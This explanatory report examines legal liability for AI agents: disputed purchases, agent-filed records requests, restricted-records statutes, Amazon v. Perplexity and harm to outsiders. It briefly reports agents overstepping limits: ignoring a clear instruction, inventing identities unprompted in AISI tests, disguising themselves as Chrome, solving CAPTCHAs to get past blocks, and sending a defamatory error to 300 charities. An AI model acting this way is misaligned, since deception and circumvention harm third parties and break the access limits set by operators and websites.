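A **consumer** can say that allowing an agent to use a card is different from agreeing to whatever it buys. Consumers cannot inspect the model or predict how it will interpret a sentence, and companies advertise these products as needing no supervision. This argument is strong when the agent ignored a clear instruction, as Operator apparently did with the eggs. It is weaker when the user made a vague request, or when they set a budget and never looked at it again.

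A merchant can reply that it delivered exactly what the order specified and never saw the conversation behind it. It also faces customers who dislike the agent's choice but claim a delivery problem. A merchant that loses too many disputes can lose its card processing. Large retailers can shift some of this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small caterer has little bargaining power. The merchant's case is weaker if it hid a no-refund term where an agent would not report it, or planted text to encourage another purchase.

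The bank has the simplest argument, which is that the credentials were genuine, the customer had supplied them and the bank never saw what the customer had asked for. Although a bank cannot know that flights are for the wrong weekend, it can notice 400 payments to one seller in 20 minutes. If it ignores such a pattern, it has less reason to leave the whole loss with its customer.

All three arguments suggest that the company providing the agent should bear the loss. It can test how the agent interprets instructions, add an approval step and spread the cost of mistakes over many customers. Mondaq considers the main unsettled risk to be disputes between users and these providers, because American payment rules do not cover them and the outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and which records survive. Wagman suggests deciding in advance that each loss falls on whoever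 could have prevented it at the lowest cost. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever merchant or bank had not adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud, which gave both a strong reason to upgrade.

Under that approach, OpenAI would pay for the eggs, because a reliable approval step would have stopped the purchase. The user would pay for the 400 clinic prices if the wallet offered a limit on the number of purchases and the user had left it off. The cost of the catering order is harder to assign. Nazir's team had built the agents themselves from OpenClaw and a general-purpose model, so they were close to being their own provider, and they could have kept the agent from emailing caterers. But the caterer could also have asked for a deposit.

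## Public and restricted records: requests, fees and limits on use

A public records office usually has to deal with whoever writes to it, whereas a business such as a caterer can refuse an agent's order. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets any person request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. Other records are available only to people with a reason the law accepts. For example, an American landlord can buy a credit report on a rental applicant but not on a neighbour.

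### How an agent files and chases a request

An agent that can search the web and send email can handle a FOIA request from start to finish:

1. It works out which agency holds the records and checks whether the agency has already published them.
2. It drafts a letter that describes the records, with a date range and the offices likely to hold them.
3. It files the letter by email or through a web portal, in the operator's name.
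4. It notes the deadline, asks about progress and answers staff who want to narrow the request.
5. It accepts or disputes any fee, or asks the agency to waive it.
6. If the agency withholds records, it writes an appeal.

Agencies charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying. Journalists and academic researchers pay only for copying, and most other people get two hours of searching and 100 pages free. An agency usually can't demand payment in advance unless the fee will exceed $250 or the requester has failed to pay before. Otherwise a promise to pay is enough, so an agent can commit its operator to a bill without using a card, as the agent in Manchester apparently did with the catering order.

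FOIAflow, a commercial service, advertises that it can handle nearly the whole request process from a one-sentence description of an investigation. The company says the service chooses the agencies, writes and files the letters, follows up on days 20, 40 and 60, and appeals as soon as a denial arrives. The letters are also supposed to include fee-waiver wording for journalists and a case for faster processing. Sending them unread is risky. A user who isn't a journalist may be claiming a fee waiver she has no right to. FOIA also requires anyone who claims a compelling need for faster processing to certify that their explanation is true to the best of their knowledge, and a user who has never seen the explanation can't honestly do that.

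### Agentic flooding

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) examine what happens when such requests become easy to make. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Their "agents" include ordinary chatbots that can search the web, so a complaint counts if a chatbot drafts it and a person sends it, even though ColonistOne did that last step on its own.

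People apply for something when they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble, so demand rises when the trouble falls. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. AI can make it easier to understand the rules, complete the forms and cope with repeated contact with officials. Many services set their budgets on the assumption that some people will give up.

Schmitz and colleagues looked for real cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to freedom of information. They used a language model with web search to find 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries.

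Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, the cause was text that had become easy to produce, which people then submitted by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own.

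These cases are good evidence that officials in many places are struggling with AI-written text, but they do not show how common the problem is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases had figures over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT. A single reviewer checked the cases and followed the model's recommendation 98% of the time, mostly to discard a candidate. The absence of autonomous agents from the cases is also weak evidence that there are none, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but cannot tell who filled in a short form.

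Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that pay well and have complicated paperwork, such as courts and tax refunds. Records requests fit this description only partly, because most bring the requester no money. But a company can make money by reselling the answers, and MIT Technology Review's *AI is straining America's open records systems* reports that start-ups are mining public data for AI products. The same article describes the clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, who handled records requests along with budgets, tax disputes and elections. One persistent agent could take up much of his week, and the burden would not show up in national statistics.

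### How many requests come from agents

Nobody has measured the share of records requests that comes from agents. The closest evidence is an early 2026 survey of federal records staff, reported in the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). Of 193 eligible participants, 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they had not, and 50% didn't know. Among those who said they had, 58% thought AI accounted for 10% or less of requests, and 26% put it between 11% and 25%.

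These are impressions of who wrote a request, not who sent it. Staff based them on stiff or oddly complex language, nearly correct legal citations, and requests that arrived seconds apart. One participant described 100 requests arriving within seconds. Only one mentioned using detection software, and another had learned from the requester that AI had been used. The FOIA Advisory Committee points out that letter generators and simple scripts produced similar requests long before language models.

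Organised campaigns also make it harder to tell which requests come from AI agents. According to CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of requests in 2024, sometimes several a minute. Metric Media, a right-wing network of more than a thousand news sites, has also filed thousands, a count its co-founder Brian Timpone disputed as too low. Neither campaign needed an agent, because a script can send the same letter to 100 agencies.

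Federal agencies received 1,501,432 FOIA requests in fiscal 2024, up 25%, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2024 Annual FOIA Reports Published* (2025), and 1,707,197 in fiscal 2025, up another 14%, according to its *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The department's compliance chief called the first increase unprecedented but couldn't comment on specific causes, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* (2025). Just over half of the second increase went to the Department of Homeland Security, where many people request their own immigration files. A rise in immigration cases could explain much of that growth without any AI.

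Requests alone don't explain why the FOIA backlog grew by 27% in fiscal 2025, since the number of full-time FOIA staff also fell by 14% that year. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, and one survey participant reported that their agency had received no requests since it laid off its intake team.

Appeals may be a better place to look for signs of AI use, because they require legal argument, which a chatbot can write for free. Federal appeals rose by 59% in fiscal 2025. In Pennsylvania, appeals rose by 64% over six months from the same period a year earlier, according to WPSU's *Fighting for public records is more common in Pennsylvania* (2026). Liz Wagenseller, who runs the state's Office of Open Records, attributes the rise partly to AI and says that appeals often cite cases that do not exist. In Britain, Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26,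 only 5% above its previous peak, and noted more appeals that looked AI-generated, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which retells a *Guardian* report.

### What a request costs

FOIA fees recover almost none of the cost of answering requests. The table shows the total cost and the fees, each divided by the number of requests received.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
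| Requests received | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Cost of FOIA work | $723.4 million | $661.4 million |
| Fees collected | $2.43 million | $2.51 million |
| Share of cost recovered | 0.34% | 0.38% |
| Cost per request | $482 | $387 |
| Fees per request | $1.62 | $1.47 |

The 2025 figures come directly from the Department of Justice, but the cost for 2024 is less certain. The department's chart labels the $723.4 million as processing costs alone and lists another $54.2 million for litigation. But the chart's 2025 bar equals the combined total for processing and litigation given in the text, so the 2024 bar is probably a combined total too. If the label is right, the two amounts together come to $518 per request. Blutstein (2025), who reported the 2024 fees on the website FOIA Advisor, gives lower costs that work out to $437 per request. Fees covered less than 0.4% of the cost under any of these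 figures.

The cost of a request also varies enormously around the average. One survey participant received a request that consisted only of the word "hello", while a search through several officials' emails can occupy staff for weeks. An agent that sends 1,000 requests could therefore cost the public less than $387,000, or more if each one asks for "any and all" emails on a subject.

### Fees, caps and identity checks

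A small filing fee would not cover the cost of handling records requests. A $5 fee per request in fiscal 2025 would have raised $8.5 million, or 1.3% of agencies' costs, before the expense of collecting it. The fee's only real use would be to discourage requests, and it would discourage the wrong people, because a funded campaign can afford $50,000 for 10,000 requests while a detained immigrant who needs his own file may not have $5. Australia has nevertheless considered bringing back fees because of AI-generated requests.

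A cap on the number of requests is more precise because it doesn't affect a person with one question. But it would hurt reporters and watchdog groups, who often file hundreds of requests. It also wouldn't limit the length of requests, which was the more common problem in Schmitz and colleagues' cases. An agent told to file no more than ten requests could put 40 questions in each.

Caps also fail if one operator can use many names, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. These checks would allow an agent to use its operator's login and would count its requests against the operator's limit. They differ from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to test whether a visitor is human, which no longer reliably keep software out. However, some people have no accepted digital identity, and FOIA is open to foreigners. Others, such as an employee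 asking about misconduct in her own agency, have good reasons not to give their names.

Two Pennsylvania state senators propose going further by letting officials deny any request that they reasonably suspect a computer program or AI wrote. Officials would often be guessing, since half of the federal staff surveyed did not know whether they had received such requests. Formal, slightly odd English can also come from a first-time requester or someone writing in a second language. Wagenseller opposes a complete ban because AI has helped many ordinary people through a complicated process, and private citizens filed most of the state's nearly 4,000 appeals last year.

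The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has taken the opposite position. Its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* announces guidance that applies existing law however a person created the request. That law already lets authorities refuse vexatious requests, and a central government department can refuse one that would take more than 24 hours of work. The department can add together similar requests from one person or campaign within 60 working days, so splitting a large request does not avoid the limit. Requesters must give their real names, so a request from an invented "Isabella Cognita" would be invalid.

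The British approach seems fairer because it is based on the work a request causes rather than how well the requester writes. A country that wanted to charge could similarly give everyone a generous free allowance, charge for requests above it, and check identity only at that point. Journalists would need an exemption, and officials would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

Officials can also make some requests unnecessary by publishing records, as FOIA requires federal agencies to do when people have requested the same records three or more times. AI agents are well suited to checking for these records before sending a request. The FOIA Advisory Committee subcommittee recommended none of the bans or human checks that some staff wanted. It asked agencies to match staffing and technology to their workload, which is sensible, but the past year's layoffs have made this harder.

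### Credit reports and driver records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit reports and most background reports that companies sell for decisions about jobs, insurance or housing. A buyer needs a purpose that the Act lists, such as deciding on a loan or tenancy the person has applied for, or following the person's written instructions. Employers also need the person's written permission. The buyer must certify the purpose and promise not to use the report for anything else. The seller must make a reasonable effort to verify the buyer's identity and stated use.

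That check matters because a false certification is easy to write. In the mid-2000s, identity thieves posed as small businesses and opened accounts with the data broker ChoicePoint, which sold them records on more than 163,000 people. In 2006, ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million for the victims. x402 lets an agent buy without an account, but a company that sold credit reports to an unidentified wallet would break the law because it must verify the buyer.

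The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 applies a similar principle to the names, addresses and photographs held by state motor vehicle departments. Congress passed it after an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. He had obtained her home address through a private investigator, who got it from California's vehicle records. The Act lists 14 permitted uses, including insurance, court proceedings and checking details that a customer has supplied. If someone knowingly obtains a person's record for any other purpose, that person can sue for at least $2,500. The Act also forbids lying to obtain a record.

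In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), lawyers used South Carolina's freedom of information law to get the names and addresses of recent car buyers. They wrote to tens of thousands of them, seeking clients for a case against car dealers, and relied on the exception for litigation. The Supreme Court held that the exception did not cover soliciting clients. An agent could easily make the same mistake. It could write a records request and might find the litigation exception, but whether the exception applied would depend on what its operator meant to do with the addresses.

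### Bank and phone records

Congress has also banned particular lies used to obtain bank and phone records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 makes it illegal to obtain a bank customer's information through a false statement to the bank or the customer. An agent that called a bank posing as the account holder, or called the account holder posing as the bank, would be doing what the Act forbids. The Act also prohibits asking someone to get the information while knowing that they will lie to get it. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years.

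The Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006 followed a scandal at Hewlett-Packard, whose investigators had obtained the call records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. Violations carry up to ten years in prison. The Act also covers people who buy such records when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained them by fraud. An operator who saw another person's call history listed on an agent's receipt would find it hard to deny having reason to suspect fraud.

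Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an agent lies without being told to. An operator who says "get his phone records any way you can" has a poor defence, but one who asks only "who has he been talking to?" and never learns that the agent impersonated a customer probably lacks the necessary intent. The AISI tests showed that an agent can invent identities without being asked, so this could happen in practice. Knowledge or intent is easier to prove once the operator has read the log and lets the agent continue.

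The United States has no general federal law against pretexting. If an agent tells a former employer a false story to learn why someone left, neither statute applies, though fraud or state privacy law might. British law is broader, because section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data from any kind of record without the consent of the organisation that controls it. An operator who saw the risk and did nothing to limit the agent could count as reckless. The only penalty is a fine.

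### Compiling a file from public sources

An agent can learn a great deal about someone without lying or buying a restricted report. Court filings, property deeds, old news stories and social media posts may all be public, but few people ever had the time to collect them on an ordinary person. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal history even though the individual entries came from public records, because a compiled summary affected his privacy more than papers scattered across courthouses. That decision limits what the government must release, but it doesn't stop a private operator from having an agent collect records from the courthouses' websites.

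American law starts to apply when someone sells the file. A company that regularly compiles such information for others to use in housing or employment decisions is a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and must keep its reports accurate and investigate disputes. Many people-search websites try to avoid these duties by forbidding customers to use their profiles for screening, but this disclaimer is not always enough. Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters while ignoring the Act. A company whose agent writes tenant reports for landlords could also be accused of acting as a consumer reporting agency. It could reply that it supplies a tool and the landlord does the compiling, which is more convincing for a general assistant than for a product advertised as a tenant checker.

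In Europe, Article 14 of the GDPR requires an operator that gets people's data from another source to notify them within a month, even if it never otherwise writes to them. It must notify them sooner if it passes the data to somebody else. An exception for disproportionate effort mainly helps research, statistics and archives. The exemption for personal activity would not cover a landlord letting a flat.

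Poland's regulator enforced this duty in 2019, when it fined Bisnode, a business information company, about €220,000. Bisnode had taken data on millions of people from public registers. It emailed those whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, because letters would have cost too much. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to inform people still in business but set aside the fine so that the regulator could recalculate it. Of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode did inform, more than 12,000 (about 13%) objected to its use of their data.

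### "Find out about this tenant"

Suppose an American landlord gives an agent a name and the instruction "find out about this tenant". The agent finds a screening company that sells a report on credit, evictions and criminal records for $35. The order form has a box for the buyer to certify that the report is only for tenant screening. The agent ticks the box, pays and summarises the report.

The landlord legally made that certification even though she never read it. The Act places the duty to certify on the person who obtains the report, and the agent ordered this one through her account. The order may not have included a certification box, since the Act also allows a general certification that covers all future orders. In that case, she promised months earlier to order reports only on applicants, and the agent may have no record of that promise.

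Whether the certification was true depends on facts that the instruction leaves out:

| Why the operator wants to know | Was "tenant screening" true? |
|---|---|
| The person has applied to rent the flat | Yes |
| A current tenant has asked to renew the lease | Probably |
| A current tenant has complained to the city about damp | No |
| The operator is a neighbour who is curious about the tenant | No |

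The agent would have typed the same words in all four cases, and every purchase would have fallen within a $50 spending limit. The agent needed to stop at the box and ask, "Has this person applied to rent from you?" A landlord who then lied would be responsible for the lie. Without that question, she might escape prosecution even if her reason was bad, because obtaining a report under false pretences is a crime only if someone does it knowingly and wilfully.

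Some screening companies contact the applicant, who confirms her identity and releases the report herself, so they don't have to rely on the landlord's word. This is also the best arrangement when an agent makes the request, because the person in the file learns of it before anyone reads the report. The neighbour's agent would not get the report unless she released it.

If the landlord turns an applicant down even partly because of the report, she must also tell the applicant so, name the company that supplied it, and explain the right to a free copy and to dispute mistakes. An agent can easily cause her to break this rule. If it gives her only the summary "not recommended, previous eviction", she may not realise that it used a screening report. An applicant who shares a name with someone who was evicted may then never find out why they lost the flat.

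## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a user's permission is enough

The landlord's agent ordered its report through her account, and the screening company never learned that software was using it. Some companies object to this. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent logged in to Amazon accounts and placed orders with the account holders' permission but without Amazon's.

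Amazon says the two companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later.

### The injunction of March 2026

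Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), a federal law against hacking that also lets victims sue. On 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that requires the claimant to show only that it is likely to win. She considered it a close question. Her conclusion depended on five premises:

1. Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. The judge treated what Comet did inside a customer's account as Perplexity's own act.
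2. It did so intentionally. Perplexity replied that any intention to enter the account belonged to the customer who gave the instruction.
3. It lacked authorisation. The judge found "strong evidence", quoted by Courthouse News, that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon".
4. It obtained information, namely the private details in the account.
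5. Amazon lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion, so staff time spent on blocking Comet can qualify.

The judge took the third premise from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. It entered Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook sent it a letter and blocked its internet addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that the owners' permission was not enough once Facebook had refused access. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can bar that person despite the friend's permission.

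California's computer access law, the CDAFA, forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access one, without permission. The judge found that Amazon would probably win under that law too.

The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there and certify that it had complied, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court to do so. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

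### The appeal and the August ruling

Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in April. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in one brief that journalists and researchers also use automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a decades-old law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

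On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside because it rejected the first premise. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning, which starts with how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The agent takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's.

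Amazon argued that the agent was Perplexity's instrument because Perplexity's servers directed where it went. The court answered that the customer enters Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". It also said the agent itself could not be the intruder, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) "contemplates access by a person" and software, however advanced, is a tool. The CFAA is also a criminal statute, and courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, customers who helped Perplexity get in might have committed a crime.

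The California claim failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the state law also covers causing access, and a server that sends an agent instructions on which button to press arguably causes access.

Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) repeats an earlier description of the March order as "a shockingly poor effort". That is harsh, since Judge Chesney had applied the closest precedent, in which Power Ventures had connected to Facebook from its own computers. But on the evidence before the court, Perplexity had not connected to Amazon that way.

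The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that courts in earlier cases asked whether a website's gate was up or down, while the Ninth Circuit asked who had gone through it. *Power Ventures* still stands, so a company that logs in from its own servers after a website refuses it access remains at legal risk. Whether an agent can lawfully make the same purchase for the same customer could therefore depend on where its browser runs.

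### The case after August

Amazon soon went back to the appeals court to keep Comet out of its store. On 10 September the court refused and left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling covered only the injunction, so the lawsuit continued in San Francisco. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

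Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the amended case. At a hearing on 20 November, she indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could avoid the August ruling because an employee who logs in to Amazon for work is not an independent customer.

On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the case but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). These claims may have survived for a reason that is again technical. If Perplexity's servers contact Amazon directly when someone uses the agent on a phone, the appeals court's first finding does not hold there. In December 2026, no injunction was in force, and the narrower lawsuit continued without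 a final judgment on any claim.

### How much the disguise mattered

Amazon alleged that Perplexity had designed Comet "to falsely portray its activities as coming from Google Chrome", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Every browser sends websites a line of text identifying itself, and an agent can name itself there too. Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, which may explain some of the resemblance. Many Chromium browsers send nearly the same line. That would not excuse hiding the agent from a website whose owner had asked to be told about it.

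Comet's disguise mattered less in court than in the public argument. Amazon's terms barred agents from customer accounts, so Comet would have been barred even if it had identified itself. The decisive fact in March was Amazon's refusal, and in August it was the route the data took. Concealment could matter more in a contract claim because it breaks an express term.

Whether an agent identified itself mattered a great deal, because a website can use a simple rule to block agents that do. This gives developers a reason to hide their agents. Someone who uses an AI to phone a business has a similar reason to hide it if they expect the business to hang up.

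### The customer's claim and the website's claim

The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's spokesman on "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". A customer may already let a browser fill in her address, use a screen reader or ask her son to place an order, and Amazon has no say in any of these. Perplexity compared its agent to the browser filling in an address. It also accused Amazon of wanting to block agents because they don't look at ads. The appeals court gave customers' choice some weight when it wrote that an injunction would impair it.

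The comparison with autofill is weak, however, because autofill doesn't send a picture of the page to another company. An account page can show years of purchases and the names and addresses of people who received gifts. The customer can consent to sharing her own details, but the recipients have not consented.

Amazon's spokeswoman, quoted by Constantin, said that services which buy from other businesses, such as food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. A restaurant has good reason to refuse a delivery app, since it will get the complaint when the app sends the wrong order. Amazon similarly has to deal with fraud, returns and orders customers say they never wanted. But a delivery app puts itself between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Comet's user remains Amazon's customer and orders through her own account.

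Amazon has a stronger interest in knowing when an agent is present than in excluding every agent. Knowing helps it investigate suspicious orders and places almost no burden on honest customers. A total ban also protects Amazon's advertising and its own shopping tools from competition, so Amazon is a poor judge of which agents are safe. But a website that learns an agent is present can then block it. A duty to identify agents would be fairer to users if websites also had to give a reason, such as a security problem, for turning one away.

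### A researcher with a newspaper subscription

People who gather information face the same conflict whenever an agent uses its operator's password to open a subscription archive, a paid database or an account page. For example, a researcher in California who pays $20 a month for a newspaper's archive might ask an agent in her own browser to save all 900 articles about hospital closures. The agent would finish in an hour at four seconds an article, while she would need 15 hours at a minute each.

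Under the August reasoning, the researcher is the person who accesses the archive, and her subscription entitles her to open every article. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the CFAA by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did it for a bribe. The researcher's downloads therefore probably don't violate the CFAA either, even if the newspaper dislikes her purpose. Some doubt remains, because the Supreme Court left open whether a contract term alone can make access unauthorized.

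The newspaper's terms are the more immediate problem, because publishers commonly forbid automated downloading and a court would probably treat the agent's clicks as hers. The newspaper might struggle to prove much financial loss, but it could close her account. The licence may also limit copying, as with documents bought through x402.

Small changes to the example alter the position:

| What happens | Who probably "accesses" the archive | Main legal risk |
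|---|---|---|
| The terms allow automated downloads | The researcher | Copyright, if she shares the articles |
| The terms forbid them | The researcher | Breach of contract and loss of the account |
| The newspaper blocks her account and the agent gets round the block | The researcher | Contract, computer access law and possibly copyright law's ban on circumvention |
| The agent runs on its developer's servers, and the newspaper has told the developer to stop | The developer | A claim like the one in *Power Ventures* |

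The third case is the most dangerous for her, and an agent could put her in it without telling her. If the website shows a CAPTCHA, the agent may solve it to finish its task. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in California found that a company whose software got past CAPTCHAs had probably broken the ban on circumvention.

In 2011, prosecutors brought criminal charges under the CFAA against the programmer Aaron Swartz, who had copied millions of articles from the JSTOR archive through MIT's network and changed his computer's address when JSTOR and MIT blocked it. He died before trial. The Justice Department has since adopted a policy against charging people merely for breaking a website's terms, but it can change that policy without Congress.

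The August ruling protects developers better than it protects users. It treats the user as the person accessing the site, which leaves the user responsible for what the agent does there. The ruling binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit's nine states.

British law might apply to the developer more easily. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers someone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to enable unauthorised access, and whether access is authorised depends on the consent of whoever is entitled to control it. The Act could therefore cover a company that sends instructions to an agent after a website has refused access, if the company knows that the access is unauthorised. British courts have not yet decided whether a subscriber can give the necessary consent for an agent's access.

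### Amazon and Shopify respond to Muse

Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* predicted that websites would rely on their terms and on technical barriers. Amazon used both against Muse, Meta's personal agent. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from the product and, when Meta declined, began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. According to Constantin, shoppers saw a notice saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to.

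The notice addresses the customer, which fits the appeals court's view that the customer is the one who enters. It also makes it hard for her to claim that she didn't know the rule. But suing its own customers would be an odd way for a retailer to enforce its terms, so the block probably matters more than the notice.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, that it scraped account data and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", which go into secure storage. Amazon's complaint about credentials and Meta's statement could both be true, because a system can store and use a password without exposing it to the model. Amazon would still have reason to ask how well Meta protects the stored credentials. The block also shows that a website can sometimes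 detect an agent that doesn't identify itself.

Shopify, which supplies the software behind many independent online shops, has built a checkout for Muse. It has less reason than Amazon to keep agents out, because it earns money when its merchants sell something, whereas Amazon also sells advertising on the pages that an agent skips. However, in 2025 Shopify added a notice to its merchants' websites forbidding agents to complete a payment without a final review step.

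A dedicated checkout removes much of the conflict in Amazon's case, because the shop knows an agent is buying and has agreed to deal with it. It does little for the researcher, who needs a newspaper to offer a similar arrangement for reading 900 articles. Until one does, her agent can log in with her password, but the newspaper's terms may forbid it.

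## Who is liable to the people an agent harms

Unlike Amazon, someone outside the transaction may not know whom to sue or have terms of use to rely on. Suppose a small London firm that advises patients asks an agent to research private clinics and share its findings with charities. The agent confuses two doctors with similar names and emails 300 charities that one of them, who has a clean record, was struck off the medical register. Two charities stop recommending her, and she loses £40,000 in fees before one of them tells her about the email.

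She could sue the firm (the operator), the developer, or the company that provides the mailbox, and she would have to prove something different against each.

### Why the agent itself cannot be a defendant

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be the firm's agent in the legal sense, own money, owe anyone a duty or be sued. A business usually has to pay for harm its staff cause because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. That rule does not apply to software, which cannot commit a legal wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that AI agents can still do things that would be civil wrongs or crimes if a human did them.

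Courts have mostly avoided the problem by treating a program's acts as those of whoever uses it. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, collects older examples. In 1972 an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. A court in British Columbia later wrote that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question". The American reasoning fits a language model as badly as the Singapore court's reasoning about trading software does, but the Canadian principle still works because the firm decided to let software send its emails.

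Exceeding instructions therefore matters less for an agent than for a human employee. An employer can escape liability if the employee was on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from an English case of 1834, but this exception does not apply to a tool. If the firm had told its agent never to mention individual doctors, that instruction would not by itself defeat her claim. It would be evidence that the firm had been careful, where liability depends on care, and might help the firm to recover money from the developer.

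An AI company, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The defendant was Workday, a company that can pay damages, although PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the screening tool as the agent. The case concerned discrimination law, and the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed.

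### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that passengers could apply after booking. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused him a refund. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

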